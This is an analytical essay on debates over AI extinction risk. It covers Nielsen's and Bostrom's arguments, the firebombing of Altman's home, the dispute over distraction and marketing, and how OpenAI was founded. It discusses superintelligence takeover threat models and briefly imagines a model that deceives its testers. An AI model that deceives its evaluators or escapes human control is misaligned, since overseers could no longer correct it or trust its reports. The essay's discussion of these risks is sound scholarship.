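The third is that if a human author can describe a route to extinction in detail, following it does not require superhuman intelligence. A story such as Sable's can contain only moves that people can think of, so it poorly illustrates an opponent that thinks of better ones. Readers who find the moves unconvincing have learned little about the danger, but it is natural for them to feel they have refuted it.

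Nielsen says the same obstacles make it hard to argue well against the risk, so they are a better excuse for vagueness than for confidence. He dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because it makes people treat the outcome like the weather, when it depends on their choices. He also sees a kind of hubris in pessimism. As a teenager he expected nuclear war and worried about overpopulation, and he learned from what followed how easy it is to confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution".

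Alexander offers a simpler reason why decent arguments fail to persuade. People hear about many possible catastrophes, from falling sperm counts to dying insects, any of which would change everything if it were true. Nobody has time to investigate them all, so most people wait for firmer evidence. This habit has often served them well. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and Alexander thinks a more drastic response would have been far worse. The habit failed in early 2020, when the coronavirus was still mostly in China and experts were telling everyone not to worry. He suggests that a persuasive book would devote less space to why alignment is difficult and more to why AI should be an exception. That is good advice for any of the speakers, since a reader can accept every step of Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's argument and still set it aside with the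 other possible catastrophes.

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that advocates have also been emphasising the wrong danger. Many people find a rogue AI implausible, he says, and so mistakenly dismiss the whole risk. He is more worried about how much power a superintelligence would give to whoever uses it. His earlier notes introduce this concern with a thought experiment that leaves AI out at first. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a cheap, simple recipe that would let one person destroy the world. This is a question about physics, and many imaginative scientists he has asked find such a recipe plausible. He then asks whether a superintelligence could discover it.

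This version doesn't depend on a machine having desires of its own, so it avoids the step that sceptics most often reject. It also calls for a different remedy, because an AI that does exactly what its users intend would not protect against a user who wanted the recipe. Nielsen thinks alignment work speeds up the dangerous technology by making it more attractive to customers and governments. A halt of the kind MIRI wants would deal with both dangers, while Russell's deferential machines would deal only with the danger of an AI pursuing its own desires.

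### Bostrom and the risk of too much fear

Bostrom stands by his warnings, though his recent writing about how well AI could turn out has led some readers to think otherwise. In a 2023 interview with the British website UnHerd, he said he still thought people were slightly less concerned about AI than they should be. But concern was rising quickly, and he had begun to worry that it might overshoot and end in a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely, but believed it would be tragic if humanity never built advanced AI.

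His next book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), asks what people would live for if machines could do everything better than they can. It assumes that humanity has already got through the dangerous period, but does not predict that it will. He told Wired that year that he had changed subject because the dangers were getting far more attention than ten years earlier and the leading companies had teams working on alignment, while hardly anyone had thought deeply about what would follow success. As early as 2014, he had told Reddit that it would be bad news if superintelligence proved to be impossible.

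A permanent ban could itself count as an existential risk, and MIRI does not want one either. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect their halt to last for decades rather than forever, and in their book's online supplement they would allow exceptions for medical AI under proper oversight. They differ from Bostrom mostly on whether a halt would ever end once governments had imposed it. Frightened voters might not care that researchers had finally solved alignment, and officials would have little to gain by trusting the researchers. But people who wait to impose a ban until they know how to lift it safely may wait too long.

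Fear of AI can also focus on the wrong risks. Alexander noted in 2025 that many Americans already hated AI because they expected it to take jobs, replace art with rubbish, help students cheat or use up water. Local opposition to data centres stems from some of the same complaints. A politician could try to satisfy these voters by restricting chatbots in schools or refusing a building permit, but either measure would do little to stop anyone building a superintelligence.

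### Threats and violence

In 2014 Bengio worried that scare stories about AI might lead a disturbed person to attack a researcher. Two episodes since then have made this worry harder to dismiss, although neither shows that a particular book or article caused anything.

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after receiving information about a man who had allegedly expressed interest in physically harming its employees. He had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group, but had said that he was no longer part of it. Wired's report, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, says that the company told staff to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo. Stop AI then identified the man as its co-founder, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, which argued that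 predictions of doom had helped to turn "abstract fears of technology into real-world threats".

The second went further. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a gate. Nobody was hurt. In a sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges that the attacker was a 20-year-old man from Texas, who then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found a document in which he appeared to admit trying to kill Altman, advocated killing others, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. Its second part was headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction".

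Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which in American law includes petrol bombs. He could face up to 20 years in prison on the first charge and is presumed innocent, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). California also charged him with two counts of attempted murder, according to *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (OPB, 2026). He pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026), and in July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

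The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. In Fortune, Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) described the questions the protest groups now faced. The man accused of the attempted firebombing had spent time in online forums about AI risk. The Colorado television station KRDO reported that, in an exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive.

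PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, condemned the attack and all other violence and harassment. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) confirms that the suspect joined its public chat server about two years earlier and says he posted 34 messages there. The head of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Mowshowitz, who had recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book, wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that "Nothing hurts your cause more."

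If the prosecutors are right, the attacker acted on a belief that AI was about to cause extinction. The FBI did not say in its statement where he got that belief, and did not mention Yudkowsky or his book. The defence's account does not rule out a connection either, since someone in a psychosis may seize on any fear that people are discussing. But millions of people have heard the warnings, and one alleged attacker is too few to show that they make violence more common. The attack also made no sense by MIRI's own reasoning, because MIRI argues that stopping one company saves nobody while its competitors carry on. Someone who has heard only that everyone will die may not know that part of the argument, so speakers who give only the short warning have good reason to reject violence when they give it.

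## The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and serves AI companies

Collier, Alexander and Nielsen criticise how people argue about extinction, but they agree that the subject matters. Many researchers who study AI's present harms think that the warnings focus on the wrong danger and that AI companies benefit from them. The distraction claim is that attention is limited, so stories about extinction leave less of it for surveillance, bias, working conditions and energy use. The marketing claim is that calling a product dangerous advertises its power and invites rules that favour large firms. Critics often make both claims at once, but either could be true without the other. For example, warnings might attract investors without making anybody care less about wrongful arrests.

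### The distraction claim

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause cited work by Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. They objected within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary "powerful digital minds".

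Their complaint was partly about who is to blame. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". If people blame a future machine, they are less likely to ask which police force bought faulty face-recognition software. The four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

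In *AI causes real harm. Let's focus on that over the end-of-humanity hype*, Bender and Hanna list wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography among the dangers of products already on sale. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* adds environmental harm, with an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

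Meredith Whittaker, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, makes a moral argument that doesn't depend on whether talk of extinction distracts people. In the interview quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to poorer people doesn't matter until then. This is a fair criticism of anyone who ignores AI until it threatens them personally, but it is less fair to Bostrom or Yudkowsky, since extinction would also kill the people Whittaker wants to protect.

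Few critics explain how talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from late 2023, collects many confident statements of the claim and finds only one that explains how this would happen. In the magazine Noema, four scientists had argued that people and institutions have finite attention and copy each other in deciding where to direct it. The post argues that this doesn't settle which subject would lose attention. Extinction stories could take attention from something unrelated to AI, or make readers more curious about everything else AI does.

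Books for general readers may make the problem worse because they tell stories well, and a paperclip machine is easier to turn into a story than a biased formula for assessing tenants. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books made the danger easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk did not necessarily lie there.

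Kapoor and Narayanan, who write a newsletter sceptical of AI hype, expect AI to transform society but have a related complaint. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that alignment is only one of many defences and that resilience is "the most neglected component today". Resilience here roughly means society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, such as when a hospital keeps working after a cyberattack. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics share its leaders' belief that superintelligence would overcome all obstacles, and so concentrate on slowing AI down.

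They do not say that warnings of extinction caused this neglect, which may be ending. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience", and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year, presumably from a very low level. The main disagreement with MIRI is about what kind of disaster to expect. A resilient hospital helps in any disaster that leaves people alive to use it, but MIRI expects a disaster that kills everyone.

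### What extinction headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in the writing would not affect the answers.

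They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines did what one would expect to fears of catastrophe, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The distraction claim also predicts that they should lower concern about immediate harms:

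| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the seven figures is negative. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass the usual statistical test by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 in the first study was clearly more than chance. The fall of 0.42 in the second study narrowly missed the threshold, but the third study, which was larger, found no such fall. Participants in the third study also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever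 headlines they had read.

Hoes had no obvious wish to help the people who warn of extinction, and she called their subject "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. In *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Mowshowitz objected to the phrase but welcomed the result, arguing that fears about AI normally reinforce each other. The rise in the first study fits that view, but the third study gives it little support. The safer conclusion is that the headlines left concern about present harms roughly unchanged.

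The experiments have important limits. The participants were volunteers on a survey website, balanced for sex and politics but not a random sample of either country, and they read a handful of headlines once, not extinction stories every week for a year. They could also rate every danger a ten, so the ratings don't capture the trade-offs faced by a newspaper with one front page or a parliamentary committee with a limited number of hearings. Because the control group read no headlines, comparing it with the extinction group cannot show what readers lose when an editor runs an extinction story in place of one about wrongful arrests.

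*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual readers, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

### Newsrooms, funders and lawmakers

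Research on news coverage fills little of this gap. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) summarise several studies in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. One covered three decades of The New York Times and found more optimism than pessimism about AI. Another compared headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found that coverage increased and became more negative. Both measured the amount and tone of AI coverage, but not what extinction stories displaced. To measure that, researchers would have to count stories about bias or surveillance in weeks when extinction was in the news and in otherwise similar weeks when it was not.

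The Effective Altruism Forum post uses Google searches to examine whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction, but also publishes the figures that count against them. After the warnings of spring 2023, searches for most present harms and for the organisations that study them held steady or rose. The author also tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of general excitement about AI, and found it indistinguishable from zero for most subjects. Interest in copyright fell moderately, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by about as much. The estimate assumes that no other hidden cause affected searches about both extinction and present harms, which the author admits is untrue.

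Three of the critics, Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan, even saw their Twitter followings jump around the time extinction was in the news, perhaps because reporters needed someone to quote on the other side.

Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much a year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. However, funders may have planned these grants before the warnings, and ChatGPT was making questions about AI generally more urgent. The sums might have been larger without the talk of extinction.

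The evidence on lawmakers is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms, which is reasonable only if those bodies do so. The House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

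Public talk of extinction faded after 2023, as *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) noted in March. It returned that September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. In an Intercept article, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. That growth also counts against the distraction claim. It came during the year after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, so their campaign cannot have left the public unable to object to anything else.

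### The marketing claim

*Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a Nature editorial from June 2023, argues that talk of extinction both distracts from present harms and serves AI companies. It says the idea of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for it, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also objects that extinction talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

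Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* says of OpenAI that "The paranoia is the marketing", and cites a post in which Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their product could end humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

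In the blog post *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher LaBossiere (2026) suggests that frightened governments will impose regulations that rich companies can afford to meet but new competitors cannot. Suppose every developer had to pay $10 million for a safety audit. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank would spend everything it had. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, similarly accuses the industry leaders who signed it of wanting to sell fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

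LaBossiere expects warnings to bring regulation, while the Nature editorial expects them to weaken the case for it. Both could be right about different rules, but a critic who treats either a new law or the absence of one as proof of the companies' cunning has made the claim untestable. A rule's effect also depends on its design, and one that applies only to the largest training runs burdens the largest companies most. Biden's order did not appear to favor them at the time, and Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter judged it good news, on balance, for people who want AI development to stay open.

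### Outside researchers and company leaders

The claim that talk of extinction is marketing fits company leaders much better than the researchers whose articles and books started the discussion. Ball calls the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. However, Bostrom was writing about superintelligence in 1998, when there was hardly an AI industry. MIRI has no AI products to sell, lost money on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and wants governments to stop the companies' most important work.

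MIRI's warnings could still help AI companies, whatever its motives. An investor could read that superintelligence would be powerful enough to kill everyone, ignore the danger, and buy shares in the companies building it. Even a halt could benefit today's leading companies by preventing anyone from overtaking them, although it would also destroy the growth their investors are paying for.

The executives have a plain conflict of interest, since they issue warnings while building the product. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, insisted that their warnings were sincere and "not a marketing stunt", according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*. He said that many executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press and admitted to more fear in private. Two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, supported him.

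If Coxon is right, the crudest version of the claim, that the fear is an act, is wrong. Lennard's version is unaffected, because she argues that the talk is convenient for the companies whatever their leaders believe. The worry about who gets to propose the remedy also remains, because the companies are well placed to propose one when a warning doesn't include it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not explained what anyone was supposed to do.

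Not every company has wanted to advertise this way. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction distractions and an absurd use of the public's time. If warning of extinction were simply good for sales, Meta's leaders would have had good reason to sign the Center's statement, but they did not.

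It is hard to establish whether the warnings have made the companies richer. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused both the rush of investment and the fear in 2023. Investors could see that millions of people were using it, and did not need the warnings to know it was powerful. The analysis adds that more investment would not by itself distract anyone from present harms, so showing that the warnings work as marketing would not prove that they distract.

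Seymour's article says the warnings have not hurt business, but this does not show that they helped. Some signs from September 2026 suggest that they did hurt. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell in the days when the warnings came out, though share prices fall for many reasons and a few days prove little. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people were asking why anyone would race towards a technology that its own builders feared. Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. A post on the writer Cal Newport's blog, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, endorsed the boycott and suggested that Congress should act next.

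### People who take both dangers seriously

Researchers who worry about extinction mostly reply that nobody has to choose between preventing it and addressing present harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), two doctoral researchers in AI safety, argue in their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that solving AI's present problems could also help to prevent extinction. This is plausible where the remedies overlap. For example, a law that let outside inspectors examine a company's models could expose both a biased lending system and a model that deceives its testers. But some measures address only one kind of harm, such as a ban on face recognition to prevent wrongful arrests or a treaty on AI chips to stop a superintelligence, so campaigners sometimes still have to decide which to ask for first.

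*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replied that Nature's editorial had ignored the consequences of being wrong. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely stop discussing it, so anyone who tells them to stop should show that the chance is tiny. This is a good reply to Nature's headline, but it doesn't address the complaint that executives dominate the conversation, which would be justified even if the danger were real.

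The Effective Altruism Forum post concludes that the dispute about distraction is unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would have little left to argue over. The same headlines about extinction will seem too many to someone who puts its chance at one in a million and too few to someone who puts it at one in ten.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published in the same month as Lennard's article, avoids that dispute. The left-wing magazine says that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophe "whether or not it will bring about our extinction", and asks why ruthless private companies should have such power over the future. It treats the executives' own warnings as a reason to oppose their products. Its title comes close to MIRI's demand, but a reader angry about surveillance or low pay could agree with it without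 accepting any of Yudkowsky's argument.

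## Influential readers: safety funding, OpenAI and the charge of speeding up the race

Some of the people who later founded or funded the leading AI companies had read the early warnings and recommended them. In August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January, Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not. He later recommended the book too, as did Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

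They acted on their concern very differently. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, which the Future of Life Institute distributed as grants. By December he and Altman had founded OpenAI to build advanced AI themselves. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, puts Musk's donations to OpenAI at $38 million or more, almost four times what he gave for safety research. Gates did much less. According to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Altman suggested Gates in June 2015 as one of five people to govern the new lab, and in October still hoped to sign him up as a donor. But Gates was not among the donors OpenAI announced.

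### How a warning can recruit builders

Anyone who argues that superintelligence could end humanity also has to argue that it is possible and would be enormously powerful, which may excite ambitious readers. Bostrom mentioned this information hazard on Reddit in 2014. Even readers who fully believe the warning can speed up the race if they decide that rivals are too careless to be trusted with such a machine and set out to build it first.

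In his February 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and said Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the topic. He understood its argument that a machine might wipe people out without ill will, and compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands. He thought humanity should fight this outcome.

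Three months later, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, according to *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a compilation on LessWrong. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Bostrom had also seen no prospect of stopping AI. There is no sign that Altman took the idea from him, but a confident reader who is told that AI is coming regardless may well conclude that it is best to build it.

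Whether Altman's plan made sense depended on how rivals would respond. Suppose that Google on its own has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a more careful newcomer has a 20% chance. If each is equally likely to build advanced AI first, the newcomer's arrival lowers the risk from 30% to 25%. But if competition makes both of them hurry and adds ten percentage points to each figure, the risk rises to 35%, which is higher than if the newcomer had stayed out.

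OpenAI's founders were soon in a hurry. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make large counter-offers to his recruits, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Ten weeks later, Musk wrote that they had to hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". By December 2016, he suspected that making OpenAI a nonprofit had been a mistake because it left people with less sense of urgency.

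Researchers still warn about the AI race while describing the advantage of winning it. Stuart Russell, an expert witness for Musk in 2026, told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he also said the first company to develop human-level AI would have "a very big advantage". A juror might take this testimony as a reason to stop the race, but it could also encourage investors to try to win it.

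### What Musk's lawsuit put on record

Musk stepped down as OpenAI's co-chair in 2018. In February 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of breaking a promise to run it as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. The case made many of the founders' emails public and put the founders under oath, so there is now better evidence for some of the steps from warning to company than for others:

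| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yudkowsky introduces DeepMind's founders to an investor | Later recollection |
| 2012 | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warns Musk about AI | Later recollection, in Musk's lawsuit |
| 2013 or 2015 | Musk and Larry Page of Google quarrel about AI | Musk's lawsuit gives 2013, his court testimony 2015 |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends *Superintelligence* | Post from the time |
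| February 2015 | Altman recommends it | Blog post from the time |
| May 2015 | Altman proposes a new lab to Musk | Email from the time |
| November 2015 | Musk commits himself to the lab | Email from the time |

The order of events weakens the case for blaming Bostrom's book. Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, traces his fear of AI to a conversation with Hassabis at a SpaceX factory in 2012, two years before the book came out. He says he tried to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013 to keep it away from Google. He names Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Bill Joy as people who had raised the same concerns before him, but does not credit Bostrom. This is one side's account, written long afterwards, but if it is right, Musk already held the book's view of AI when he recommended it.

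Musk's quarrel with Larry Page is harder to date. Musk testified in April 2026 that "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", meaning someone who favours humans over intelligent machines. Page may have said this in 2013, two years before Musk did anything about founding a lab, or in 2015, when Musk had already read Bostrom. In either case, Musk's stated reason for acting was that a powerful rival did not share his fear. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* found that the founders' dread of Hassabis recurred throughout the documents.

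The clearest written link between Musk's fear and OpenAI is an email he sent to Altman in November 2015. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest existential threat of the near future, "action should follow belief", even if it left him less time for his other companies. He wrote this before he had a lawsuit to win, so it is better evidence of his motives than anything he told the jury.

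Musk probably had motives besides fear. OpenAI's lawyer mocked his picture of himself as "the paladin of safety and regulation", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), and the judge remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described. In a 2017 dispute over turning OpenAI into a business, Musk wanted to be chief executive with initial control. Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, objected that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control" of the technology, and reminded him that they had founded OpenAI partly to stop Hassabis from becoming a dictator.

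Musk's second *Complaint* (2024), filed in federal court that August, alleges that Altman "feigned altruism" and pretended to share Musk's fears to get his money. By Musk's dates, Altman published his blog post about a week before he approached Musk. A public essay is an indirect way to win over one donor, though Altman could have written it for that purpose.

In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The court did not have to decide where the founders' fears had come from. The judge had told the lawyers that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

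The emails also suggest that the founders had drawn an odd lesson from Bostrom. He had worried mainly that nobody would be able to control a superintelligence, and Altman had repeated that worry in his blog post. Yet the plan for OpenAI dealt mostly with the risk that the wrong person might control one. The founders would spread AI widely so that many people with similar machines could keep each other in check.

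Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander pointed this out in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his previous blog, Slate Star Codex. He complained that people kept asking who would "use" a superintelligence, "as if it were a microwave or something". He wrote that even if Dr. Evil were the one to control the first one, humanity should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because that would be more than it had any right to expect.

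In January 2016 somebody sent Musk the essay, and he forwarded it to his colleagues at OpenAI. Sutskever replied that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building advanced AI, and that everyone should share the benefits but not necessarily the science. Musk answered, "Yup". Eight years later he complained in court, among other things, that OpenAI had kept the design of GPT-4 secret. The essay was well argued and reached OpenAI's leaders within three weeks of publication. It may have made them more cautious about publishing their research, but they continued to develop advanced AI.

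### Yudkowsky, Thiel and DeepMind

The charge of helping to start the race is stronger against Yudkowsky than against Bostrom, and it goes back further. DeepMind's founders were looking for money in 2010, when few investors took human-level AI seriously. By the usual account, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, an investor and donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers.

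In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a post reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's term for AI with the full range of human abilities. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

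That last claim needs some caution, because Altman was recalling events from more than seven years earlier. Smoking Robot treats the post as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had criticised Altman two months before. Yudkowsky dreads AI, so Altman may have been teasing him by saying that he had done more than anyone to speed it up. In his emails to Musk from May and June 2015, Altman justified the new lab by the need to beat Google and did not mention Yudkowsky.

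Even without that claim, Yudkowsky plausibly contributed indirectly to the founding of OpenAI. He helped DeepMind find an investor, Hassabis then alarmed Musk, and Musk's fear of DeepMind led him to fund OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees who put more weight on safety founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. At least three of the leading companies therefore had founders who thought AI was dangerous and did not trust the people already building it.

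One commenter on the email archive concluded that people should accept that AI will come but refuse to hasten it. The founders rejected that rule as naive and tried to steer the race by joining it, which the commenter thinks made things much worse.

### What would have happened anyway

OpenAI joined a race that had already begun. Cheap hardware had made deep learning, the method behind modern AI, practical by the early 2010s, and companies were already competing for the few people who understood it. In February 2016 Brockman listed what rivals were paying, including a verbal offer from Facebook to one researcher of about $1.25 million a year. Google also invented the transformer, the design on which today's language models depend, and would have had that design, the money and the chips even without OpenAI.

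OpenAI did more with that idea than Google did at first. It showed that a transformer trained on enough text could do many tasks without separate training for each. It also published detailed papers on how it built its early models, which let outsiders copy and extend them. In 2022 it released ChatGPT, while Google was keeping its own chatbot from the public. OpenAI probably brought forward the rush of money and talent into AI by some years, though nobody can measure how many.

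Musk argues that OpenAI would very likely never have started without him. That claim suited his case in court, but the emails partly support it. When Brockman planned to announce $100 million in funding, Musk told him to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He would have had less reason to make that promise if he had not feared AI.

Another commenter on the archive suspects that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and will always find a reason why they must do it themselves. Even if that is true, somebody had to convince them that AI was the most important thing. Altman might have reached that view without Bostrom, because he had been interested in AI since he was a student in Stanford's AI lab.

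OpenAI's success was also far from certain. In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, whom he had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, agreed, and added that a lab too poor to compete might be making things worse by publishing research that Google could copy for free. If OpenAI had failed, few people would now blame the warnings for its creation.

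The charge is weak against *Superintelligence* alone, because Musk was afraid of AI before the book existed and Google would have continued without him or the book. It is much stronger against the whole body of warnings, including Yudkowsky's essays and what Hassabis told Musk in private, because OpenAI's founders cite the danger of AI in their emails as a reason to build it.

### Money and people for safety research

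The same readers also paid for work on the problem. Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) calls a donation from Musk the first major funding for technical research on AI safety. Before that, the field consisted mostly of a few philosophers and self-taught theorists. The money allowed ordinary computer scientists to treat alignment as a research subject rather than a hobby.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute became an entry point for newcomers. According to Ough, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time there before they helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Another researcher at the institute, Owain Evans, helped produce a test that major developers still use to check whether models tell the truth.

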